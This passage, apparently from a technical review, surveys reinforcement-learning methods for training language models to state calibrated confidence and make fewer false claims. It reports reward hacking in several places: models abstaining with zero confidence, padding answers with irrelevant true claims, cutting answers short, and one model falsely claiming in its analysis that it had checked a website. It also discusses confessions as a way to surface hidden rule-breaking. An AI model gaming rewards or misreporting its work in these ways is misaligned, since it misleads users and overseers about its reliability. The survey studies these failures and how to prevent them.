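|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only reward | 53% | 63% | 21% | 66% |
| RLCR reward | 51% | 63% | 20% | 65% |
| Brier term doubled | 0% | 53% | 10% | 65% |
| Logarithmic | 0% | 20% | 2% | 65% |

The faulty rewards did little damage where the model was usually right, as on the complete HotpotQA. Where it was often wrong, it stopped trying to answer and gave responses such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This difference may explain why Damani and colleagues saw no hacking on HotpotQA, since they tested the logarithmic version on questions that included all the necessary passages. Rewarding calibration alone reduced accuracy to almost zero on every dataset.

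Tan and colleagues also found that the logarithmic score is safe when scaled down to about a fifth, with accuracy staying close to that of correctness-only training. At that scale, the incentive to answer wrongly remains only below a confidence of 1/203. A developer can remove it by clipping, which treats any confidence beyond a set limit as equal to that limit.

### RLCR inside and outside its training domain

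Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question normally takes two particular paragraphs to answer, and they removed none, one or both to vary the evidence available to the model. The model had to reason, answer, write an analysis of what might be wrong, and then state its confidence. They used GRPO with 32 rollouts per question and did not divide the advantages by the standard deviation.

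The table compares RLCR with a correctness-only reward on HotpotQA and on six other datasets that cover general knowledge, science, common sense and maths. The third row adds a classifier, a second model of the same size that judges whether each answer is right.

| | HotpotQA: correct | AUROC | Calibration error | Other datasets: correct | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
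| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR removed almost all of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. After correctness-only training, the model stated close to 100% confidence in nearly every answer, and its AUROC of 0.50 means that its stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

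On datasets other than HotpotQA, correctness-only training made calibration worse than before training, while RLCR roughly halved the calibration error. RLCR's average error of 0.21 is still large, and the error varied widely between datasets. It was 0.06 on TriviaQA but 0.34 on SimpleQA, where the model got only 12.1% of answers right.

CommonsenseQA shows why calibration error can mislead on its own. The model trained only for correctness had a calibration error of 0.09 on this dataset, compared with 0.30 for RLCR. But it stated 85–100% confidence on every dataset, and CommonsenseQA was easy enough that it got about 90% of the answers right. The model's AUROC was 0.50, compared with 0.73 for RLCR.

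One SimpleQA question is about who won the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, in 2018; the correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The model trained only for correctness named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model named a "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence, a much less harmful error if the user sees the number. But in its analysis, the RLCR model also claimed that the Oceanography Society's website gives no information about the winner, although it had no way to visit a website. The reward depends only on the final answer and the confidence, so it does not discourage false statements in the analysis.

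The analysis contributed less to calibration than the reward did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Skipping the analysis also cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113.

RLCR worked less well with some other models and subjects. With Qwen3-8B, it only reduced the HotpotQA calibration error from 0.36 to 0.23. When Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths, RLCR matched the classifier's calibration error of 0.10 but was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.78). A short supervised stage with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 closed this gap, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. Many of the new errors were formatting mistakes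 in which the model worked out the correct answer but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning against this to the prompt brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

They also trained a model with an abstention reward of 0.5, then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, ten times that of RLCR. An abstention reward teaches a model whether its chance of being correct is above or below one threshold, which is much less information than a probability.

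### Averaging over every user's threshold

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, a project led by ByteDance, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also arrived at the RLCR reward, but they started from Kalai and colleagues' open rubric, stating a random threshold *t* in each training prompt. The threshold had little effect on the model, which abstained too often even when errors carried no penalty and stayed overconfident when the prompt required certainty. Mohamadi and colleagues had a similar result with penalties stated in the prompt.

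Wu and colleagues then had the model state a confidence *q* and applied the threshold afterwards, showing the answer only if *q* was at least *t*. To reward this, they used the scheme in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2*t* − 1, and averaged the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For thresholds up to *q* the model answers, and for higher ones it abstains. The average for a correct answer is

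$$q + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2q - q^2$$

and for a wrong answer it is −*q*². These are exactly the two RLCR rewards. Training on the Brier score therefore amounts to preparing for a population of users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most users have thresholds near the extremes, the same calculation gives a clipped logarithmic score.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. They compared it with much larger models that were only prompted to state their confidence. They used a smoothed calibration error that does not depend on the choice of bins. The last column shows the measure they emphasise. It averages the ratio of right to wrong answers over all thresholds and gives the logarithm of the increase over the ratio when the model answers everything.

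| | Correct | AUROC | Calibration error | Gain from abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.084 |
| Correctness-only reward | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.101 |
| Brier reward, one confidence per response | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.802 |
| Brier reward, confidence for each step (product) | 38.5% | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.806 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.207 |
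| o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.515 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.071 |

The 4B model was clearly better than the larger ones at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This is impressive for its size, though it had trained for the task and they had not. Its gain of 0.806, against GPT-5's 0.207, measures improvement from each model's own starting point. The published figures imply that the 4B model's ratio of right to wrong answers rose from about 0.6 to 1.4, while GPT-5's rose from 2.1 to 2.6, so a user would still have got more right answers per error from GPT-5.

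Wu and colleagues mostly trained with the older algorithm, in which a second model estimates the expected reward. When the reward depends only on correctness, this model estimates the probability that the answer is right. Its estimate at the end of the response was an unexpectedly good alternative to stated confidence, with a calibration error of only 0.06 on BeyondAIME.

### Flagging individual claims

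A long answer may contain one doubtful step among many sound ones. Wu and colleagues therefore also trained the model to divide its final solution into steps and give a confidence for each, so that an interface could highlight steps whose confidence fell below the user's threshold. Their labels showed only whether the final answer was right, so they had to combine the step confidences into one number to score a response.

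Multiplying the confidence values for each step treats the steps as independent chances to fail. Ten steps at 80% give an overall confidence of about 11%, which may be accurate for a wrong solution even though 80% is too high for every step in it. If the overall confidence is instead the lowest value, at least one step must drop to 11% to give the same result, which encourages the model to identify the weakest step.

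When GPT-5 judged the individual steps, the minimum had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the product and 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini had a lower calibration error (0.13 compared with 0.26), mainly because 89% of its steps were right and it stated high confidence in nearly all of them. The trained model's flags were more informative, although only 54% of its steps were right. The second model's estimate did not help here because it dropped where the reasoning reached a contradiction rather than at the earlier mistake that caused it.

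### From maths to facts

Wu and colleagues also tested the same 4B model on SimpleQA, although they had trained it only on maths. Training with the Brier reward reduced its calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46. That is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45 but well above Grok 4's 0.31 and GPT-5's 0.10, although Wu and colleagues describe it as on par with both Gemini and Grok.

They conclude that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge. The rise in AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 supports this to some extent. But the model got only 5.8% of the questions right, so a calibration error of 0.46 suggests that it stated about 50% confidence on average. A model that gave 6% confidence every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated. Training on maths made the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but still left it far too confident on SimpleQA.

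### Training the confidence without the answer

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of deliberate wrong answers in another way. The researchers had the model answer first, then treated the answer as fixed and trained only the confidence that followed, on a scale from 0 to 10. Since the reward never acts on the answer, even a logarithmic score for calibration alone gives the model no reason to answer badly. They clipped the score because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

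With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A small classifier reading the model's internal activations had a similar calibration error but a lower AUROC of 0.82. On medical exam questions, which were not in the training data, calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA, calibration error stayed at about 0.29, although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

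This approach suits developers who already have a model whose answers they like, but it may be weaker than training answers and confidence together. Damani and colleagues tried a similar method on a model already trained only for correctness, using the Brier score to train just its analysis and confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% on HotpotQA and calibration error fell to 0.08, but AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suspect the earlier training left a poor starting point, with too little variety in the model's responses.

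### Words that match the model's own uncertainty

These methods all compare a model's stated confidence with whether its answer is right. Faithful calibration instead aims to make stated confidence match the model's internal uncertainty. Researchers usually estimate that uncertainty by asking the model the same question many times and checking how much its responses agree.

Being faithful to the model's own state can conflict with being calibrated about the world. If a model gives the same wrong date in all twenty attempts, "I'm certain" describes its state faithfully but is badly calibrated. If its attempts are split between two dates and it states one without hedging, the statement is unfaithful even if the date is right. Faithful wording would let readers spot that kind of guess, but not a consistent misconception.

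*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, Yale and Google, 2026) presents RLMF, a method for training models for faithful calibration. The model states its confidence in each sentence it writes, and the reward combines faithfulness with accuracy, ordinary calibration and correct formatting. The model also predicts how faithful its stated confidences are, and training gives more weight to responses where this prediction is accurate.

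Suppose a response has four sentences and the stated confidence is close enough to the sampled agreement in three of them. Its faithfulness *F* is 0.75. If the model predicted *F̂*, the quality of its self-judgment is

$$Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2$$

A prediction of 0.95 gives *Z* = 0.96, and a prediction of 0.25 gives 0.75. If the response is more faithful than the average of its group, the faithfulness part of its advantage is multiplied by 1 + *Z*. Responses below the average get no multiplier, so a good self-judgment does not raise the advantage of an unfaithful response.

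The multiplier changes fairly little with the accuracy of the self-judgment. In this example, a prediction that is off by half the scale still gets 1.75, compared with 1.96 for a good one. Much of the multiplier's effect is therefore to make faithfulness count nearly twice as much in the better responses. The main comparison with plain reinforcement learning removes the whole multiplier, so it doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of accurate self-judgment.

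Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions about obscure facts from the PopQA dataset and tested on ten datasets. Faithfulness is scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The Brier score measures how closely confidence matches accuracy.

| | Faithfulness | Correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
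| RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 and 0.70 for faithfulness when given a prompt designed to improve it. RLMF helped Qwen far more than Llama, since plain reinforcement learning had failed to improve Qwen's faithfulness outside its training data. RLMF made Llama more faithful than plain reinforcement learning did but gave it a worse Brier score, 0.26 against 0.20, so a developer who mainly wants fewer confident falsehoods would prefer plain reinforcement learning for Llama.

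Few people want a percentage after every sentence, so a second model rewrites the response with phrases such as "probably" instead. It receives the text, suitable hedges for each confidence score and details of the audience. The rewriting barely changed average faithfulness, which was 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. Human judges preferred the results to those of an earlier supervised method in at least 95% of comparisons for naturalness, variety, helpfulness and suitability. Because this step is separate, a developer can change the style without repeating the reinforcement learning. Testing how well these gains transfer would help show whether they reflect a more general self-knowledge.

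### Confessions

A model could also answer first and disclose any problems afterwards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early proof of concept. After its main answer, the model writes a second output, the confession, reporting whether it broke instructions or took unintended shortcuts. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, researchers added this step to GPT-5's reinforcement learning 25% of the time and asked the model to report any violations of OpenAI's safety policy.

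The reward for the confession depends only on whether it is honest. On its alignment blog, OpenAI compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep whatever it earned by misbehaving. Because an admission is not penalised, the method is meant to make telling the truth the easiest way to earn the reward. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the method missed few cases of misbehaviour.

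When the confession is rewarded separately from the main answer, a model has no incentive to hide a bluff, but it still has an incentive to bluff. Suppose it has a 30% chance of being right, the main answer is rewarded only for correctness, and an honest confession earns *h*. Guessing with full confidence and then confessing has an expected reward of 0.3 + *h*, while abstaining and truthfully reporting that it did nothing wrong earns *h*. Bluffing therefore raises the expected reward by 0.3, the same amount as it would without the confession.

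Deducting points from the main answer after a confession would reduce that advantage but give the model a reason not to confess. The main reward itself has to discourage bluffing, as the RLCR reward or a large enough penalty for wrong answers does.

Training the confession could also affect the main answers, since the same model produces both. *Split Personality Training* raises the possibility that this harms task performance, and instead puts the honest reporter in added weights that are switched off while the model answers.

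A confession is also only as trustworthy as the check on its honesty. An admission that the model broke a rule is often easy to verify, because the evidence is in the transcript. A claim to have found no problems can be as hard to check as the original answer, and training will reinforce it if the judge accepts it too readily. For factual questions with known answers, a developer could check a confession of guessing against the model's success rate over repeated attempts. Even an honest confession protects the user only if the user receives it with the answer or a monitor reads it before the answer is sent.

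## Checking each claim against sources during training

Most of the rewards described so far depend on classifying each response as right, wrong or an abstention. This doesn't suit a biography or a medical explanation, which may contain thirty claims of which twenty are true, and which usually has no reference answer. To train models on such answers, researchers check the claims against documents during training and turn the results into a reward.

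### From a long answer to one number

In the usual verifier, a language model first splits the answer into claims short enough to check separately. A claim such as "she moved there in 1912" can't be checked alone, so the pipeline in *FactCorrector* (2026) has a model replace pronouns and incomplete names with the full names from the answer. A search engine then finds documents on each claim, and a language model judges whether they support it. Finally, a formula combines the verdicts into one reward.

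Each claim needs its own search and judgement, so longer answers take more work to check. Related claims also lead to nearly identical searches, which *EAVer* (Yu, 2026) tries to avoid by grouping claims and reusing the evidence. VeriScore, a checker from 2024 that several of these projects use, originally took about two minutes per response. At that speed, checking the 16,000 responses from a training run with 4,000 questions and four rollouts for each would take 22 days if done one after another. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), a project from Meta, cut the time to under five seconds per response by running searches and model calls in parallel, with 32 high-end graphics processors for the checking alone. The paper cites an estimate that human checking would cost about $4 per response, which comes to $64,000 for the run.

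Every step also makes errors, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) measured them for VeriScore. In two runs on the same responses, VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. It sometimes treated a bare song title as a claim, or counted "was a community leader" twice because of a small difference in wording.

The choice of documents matters even more. A true claim gets the same verdict as a false one if the search finds no support for it. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. A verdict of "supported" also doesn't require the supporting pages to be independent of one another.

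Two of the paper's authors then labelled 300 claims by hand. Among the claims they agreed on, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. During training, a wrongly rejected claim lowers the reward for a true statement, so these errors would push a model toward facts that are easy to find online.

### Short answers and padded answers

Suppose the reward is precision, the share of an answer's claims that the documents support. An answer with three claims, all supported, scores 1. An answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.9, although it gives the reader six times as many supported facts. If both appear in the same GRPO group, the shorter answer gets the higher advantage, which trains the model to make fewer claims.

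Other formulas rank the answers differently. The table assumes the verifier makes no mistakes. The last column is for the 20-claim answer with 20 true but off-topic claims added.

| Reward | 3 claims, all true | 20 claims, 18 true | The same 20, plus 20 off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims ÷ all claims | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| True claims ÷ (all claims + 1) | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 1 if every claim is true, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
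| F1, expecting 20 true claims | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Adding 1 to the denominator avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims, but it also reverses the ranking of the first two answers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the number of true claims in the answer divided by the number expected, capped at 1. F1 doesn't reward brevity, but like both precision formulas, it scores the padded answer higher than the unpadded one.

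*Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses the opposite fault, which occurs when rewards count only how many checklist items an answer covers. A model can then add poor material without penalty. The paper also uses a harmonic mean, but it counts a statement toward precision only if the statement is both correct and necessary. By that standard, the padded answer's precision would be at most 18/40, or 0.45.

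### Adding detail and relevance to the reward

In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, that few details about his work were available, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. They therefore designed a reward with three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu B$$

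Here *T* is the number of claims in the answer and *F* is the number that the documents support. The middle term rewards detail, but each further claim adds less than the one before. *B* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first went through supervised training on 3,000 questions, then reinforcement learning on 4,000 more, using a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. The table shows averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

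| | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Supervised stage only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Supervised, then preference training | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Precision term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
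| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The main result, a 23.1-point drop in the share of unsupported claims and a 23% increase in the number of supported ones, comes from training with the precision and relevance terms but not the detail term. Detail increased anyway, probably because the 1 in the denominator already favours longer answers. This would also explain why training on the precision term alone produced padding rather than very short answers. Those answers contained more supported facts than before, but GPT-4o rated them lower because some had little to do with the question.

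Preference training on pairs of answers, which needs no checking during the run, raised precision almost as much as reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning with the relevance term did better mainly on win rate, 54.4% against 37.8%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models for checking in training and in the final test, but both followed the VeriScore method, so the test could miss the same errors as the reward. They did not have people check the results.

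The relevance term is also small, adding at most 0.1 at μ = 0.1, while the precision term can add almost 1. Amatya and colleagues first trained the same base model with this reward without the relevance term. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model admitted that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. If the model had stopped after the admission, it would have scored 0 because there would have been no claims to count, the same score as an answer in which every claim is false. The precision term therefore still rewards guessing, since even one correct guess among twenty claims earns 1/21.

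With the full reward, 36% of the biographies in their rerun contained true but irrelevant claims. That was at the low end of the range for models that wrote long answers, so the rerun shows that the method rewards padding but not that training increased padding. Precision hardly changed in the rerun, going from 35.1% to 34.2% on biographies and from 61.8% to 62.4% on a set of general questions. The first run, without the relevance term, had gained 1.1 and 2.8 points. The number of supported claims fell in both runs. Both used about a tenth of the original training steps and updated only a small set of added weights, so they are a poor test of the full method, but they suggest that it needs a lot of training to work. Four other methods for improving factuality, including KnowRL, did no better when Amatya and colleagues trained them on this base model. Only one clearly beat the untrained model,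 and it did so on precision by cutting its biographies to a few words.

### Rewarding only answers without contradictions

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses an all-or-nothing reward called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward. It is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the response and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole response against eight passages at once, without extracting claims. The passages come from up to ten web pages that the team downloaded for each question before training. Checking this way was two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

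The argument against graded scores is that partial credit gives a model too many ways to raise its score without becoming more accurate. It can add true but irrelevant facts, replace details with vague statements that are hard to get wrong, or adopt a style that the verifier scores more highly. Small verifier errors also change a graded score, and the model then learns from those errors. With the binary reward, padding doesn't raise an answer's score, whether or not the answer contains errors.

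They trained Qwen3-8B with several rewards on questions from real chatbot users. The fourth column shows results on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge open-ended replies. AlpacaEval is also one of the ten general tests averaged in the last column.

| | Wrong claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval | Ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
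| Preference training | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reward from a general quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

On long answers, the binary reward did only slightly better than the graded one, but it avoided the large drop on AlpacaEval. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model made about 16 fewer wrong claims per biography. Scores for maths, reasoning and code held steady or rose. With Qwen3-4B, the share of wrong claims fell from 66.2% to 37.7%, and the general average fell slightly, from 58.7 to 58.2.

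The graded reward in this comparison had no relevance term, so the result does not show that a binary reward beats the full formula of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. The team also used the general tests during training, stopping a run if any of those scores dropped by more than 10%.

On short questions, the model learned to abstain on 55.2% of PopQA, which asks about obscure facts, and 27.5% of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The published figures imply that correct answers fell from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from 49% to 44% on GPQA, while wrong answers fell by 44 points on PopQA and 22 on GPQA. About 95% of the answers it stopped giving on PopQA had therefore been wrong, and about 83% on GPQA. Before training, 78% of all its PopQA answers and 51% of its GPQA answers were wrong, so the model was declining selectively, especially on GPQA. When the prompt required an answer,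 it was as accurate as before training.

This is surprising, because answering never earns more than abstaining. An abstention contradicts nothing, so it earns 1, the same as a correct answer, and answering breaks even only when it is 100% likely to be correct. The model keeps answering because it is penalized for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. It can raise its reward with the least drift by changing the responses most likely to be wrong and leaving the rest alone.

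The penalty's strength is therefore critical. Longer answers are less likely to earn the reward. If each claim has a 5% chance of contradicting a document, an answer with three claims earns the reward 86% of the time and one with twenty only 36%. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient to 0.001 in one test, the model earned the reward with very short, uninformative replies. Raising it to 0.003 prevented this. The right value seems to vary, since the main run with the 8B model used 0.001 and the model kept its AlpacaEval score.

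Checking for contradictions also misses made-up claims that no document mentions, such as an invented childhood for a little-known painter. The final test on long answers was stricter. It counted a claim as correct only if documents supported it, and the trained models still did much better on it.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) had less success with both rewards in *Only Say What You Know*. They trained four models with each reward and scored them by F1 on five sets of long-answer questions.

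| | Before training | Share of claims supported | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The missing gains can't be explained by the fact that F1 also counts detail. If a biography should contain 20 true claims, the averages that Chen, Asai and colleagues report for Qwen3-8B imply a rise in F1 from about 35 to 51. On biographies, Luo and colleagues measured 39.9 before training and 40.1 after, so their version of the training evidently changed the model much less. They raised F1 by 3 to 10 points with a supervised method that teaches a model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build the answer from the reliable ones.

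### Shrinking answers and three countermeasures

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from Peking University and Xiaomi, also uses an all-or-nothing reward but still splits answers into claims. An answer earns a reward of 1 only if the reference material supports every claim in it. For some training questions, the model receives a reference text thousands of words long and must stay faithful to it. For others, it answers from memory, and only the verifier receives the documents.

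The reward also subtracts up to 0.2 for garbled or repetitive text and up to 0.2 for thin content, but the answers still got shorter. The table shows results before and after training. It covers questions with a source text (FACTS Grounding), biographies (FActScore) and general long-answer questions (LongFact). The numbers of correct and wrong claims are calculated from the published claim counts and accuracies.

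| | Answers with no wrong claim | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, source text | 47.1% → 79.4% | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 5.0% → 44.2% | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, general | 38.0% → 73.0% | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| MiMo-7B, source text | 35.0% → 79.4% | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 1.0% → 10.0% | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
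| MiMo-7B, general | 32.0% → 51.5% | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |

On biographies, where most claims had been wrong, training removed errors and kept about as many correct claims. Where the models had already been mostly right, training removed many more correct claims. On the general questions, Qwen lost six correct claims per answer while removing two wrong ones. The first column also makes the models look better than they are, because a refusal contains no claims and counts as an answer without errors. The trained Qwen refused about 30% of the biography questions.

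A deduction of 0.2 is too small to prevent this. A sparse answer that is certain to be right scores 0.8, while a detailed answer scores 1 if it is entirely right and 0 if it contains any error. The detailed answer therefore has a higher expected score only if it has more than an 80% chance of being entirely right. With 20 independent claims, each would have to be about 98.9% likely to be true.

Wang and colleagues tried two alternatives to the deduction for thin content. One gave a bonus when a judge model found the answer more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy. This hardly changed the number of claims. They suspect the judge preferred the shorter answers anyway because the original ones contained so many errors. The other alternative rewarded the number of claims divided by the number in the original model's answer. Answers became longer late in training, but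 accuracy was lower on every test than with the deduction or the bonus. This ratio counts both true and false claims, whereas the detail term of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues counts only supported ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of method depends on whether an application needs accuracy or detail more.

They also compared their all-or-nothing reward with one based on the share of claims supported. The graded reward gave slightly better claim accuracy and about as many flawless answers, so the all-or-nothing reward may help more by protecting the general quality of replies than by improving accuracy. Checking every claim in the model's reasoning as well, somewhat as FSPO does, took a lot of computation and had mixed results. It helped on questions with a source text but hurt on LongFact, possibly because the verifier counted tentative ideas as false claims even when the model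 later corrected them.

### Checking whether a citation exists

References to scientific papers are much easier to check than some other claims, because a simple program can match them against database records without asking a language model. *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a Stanford course project by Goyal, used such a program as the verifier. The program looks up each reference in two large indexes of scholarly work, CrossRef and OpenAlex, and compares the title, authors, journal and year. On a test set of 47 references, it accepted no fake ones and wrongly rejected about 8% of the real ones.

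The reward for an answer with *N* references is

$$R = \frac{N_{\text{real}} - 2N_{\text{fake}}}{N} - 0.1 \times (\text{share of sentences without a citation})$$

and an answer with no references gets −1. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invented 85.5% of its references on 40 medical questions. After 750 steps of GRPO on questions about COVID-19, it invented 76.7%, and further training brought no improvement. The number of real references rose by 71%, from 168 to 287 over 160 answers, while the total per answer stayed between 7 and 8. The model also learned to leave out DOIs, the codes that identify individual papers, which it had often made up. The share of references with a DOI fell from 54% to 14%.

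Goyal looked for signs of reward hacking, such as repeating the same few references across questions or citing very little, and found none. But the reward can favor citing nothing. If a fraction *v* of the references is real, the first term equals 3*v* − 2, which is below −1 whenever *v* is less than a third. The trained model averaged −1.31, so it would have scored higher by citing nothing. It may not have learned to do this because it almost always included references, which would leave GRPO with few answers without references to reinforce.

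The gain is modest. More than three quarters of the references were still fake, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did better without this training, at 68.5%. The trained model has to produce references from memory, and this training can't supply ones it never learned.

The verifier checks only that a paper exists, not whether it is relevant or supports the sentence that cites it. When Goyal asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on that subject. The trained model cited better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. A false medical statement that cites a real but unrelated paper would receive the same reward as a true statement that cites the right source.

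## Training search agents to compare sources

The verifiers in the previous section looked up evidence for answers that a model had already written. A search agent has to find and evaluate evidence itself before it answers. It has to detect when two web pages repeat the same report, when one page contradicts another, and when it hasn't yet found enough evidence to answer.

### One reward for a whole search

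*Search-R1* (2025) describes the basic training loop. The model receives a question and reasons about it in writing. When it writes a query between two special markers, the training program sends the query to a search engine and adds the resulting documents to the model's context. The model then reasons again and either searches further or answers. The only substantial reward for the whole rollout comes from a simple rule that compares the answer with a reference answer. Two models trained this way scored 41% and 20% higher, in relative terms, than comparison systems that add retrieved documents to the prompt. *ReSearch* (2025) uses a similar loop with GRPO and gives the model no examples of good searching to imitate.

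A reward based only on the final answer doesn't depend on how the agent reached it. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University, Tencent and Renmin University, illustrates this with four rollouts that all correctly answer "1945" and earn a reward of 1. One cites two independent sources. Another cites three pages that all repeat the same source. In the other two, the agent has found a document that contradicts the answer. It ignores the document in one and cites it as support in the other.

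If these four rollouts formed a GRPO group, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing. If the group also contained a wrong answer, all four would get the same positive advantage, so training would reinforce misciting a source as strongly as checking one.

To see how often this happens in practice, Zhao and colleagues audited 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, that had passed the service's own correctness check. In 85 of them (33.2%), the agent cited several pages that traced back to one origin. In 32, it overlooked a conflict between its sources, and in 27 it cited only one source or no valid source at all. Another 85 had none of the faults the audit looked for. The data are mostly Chinese and come from one service, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere.

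### Six checks on one answer

Zhao and colleagues' framework, Cross-Source Evidence Grounding, uses a language model as a judge. The judge reads the question, all the retrieved documents and the answer with its citations, then applies up to six checks in order. It stops at the first failure and labels the answer with the number of the failed check. An answer that passes every applicable check is labeled 7.

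Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the agent answers 1945.

| Check | The answer fails if | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | it cites nothing, or cites a page about a different bridge | 1 |
| Several sources | only one cited page supports the year | 2 |
| Independence | the cited pages are two news sites reprinting the city's press release | 3 |
| Conflict | another retrieved page says 1947 and the answer ignores it | 4 |
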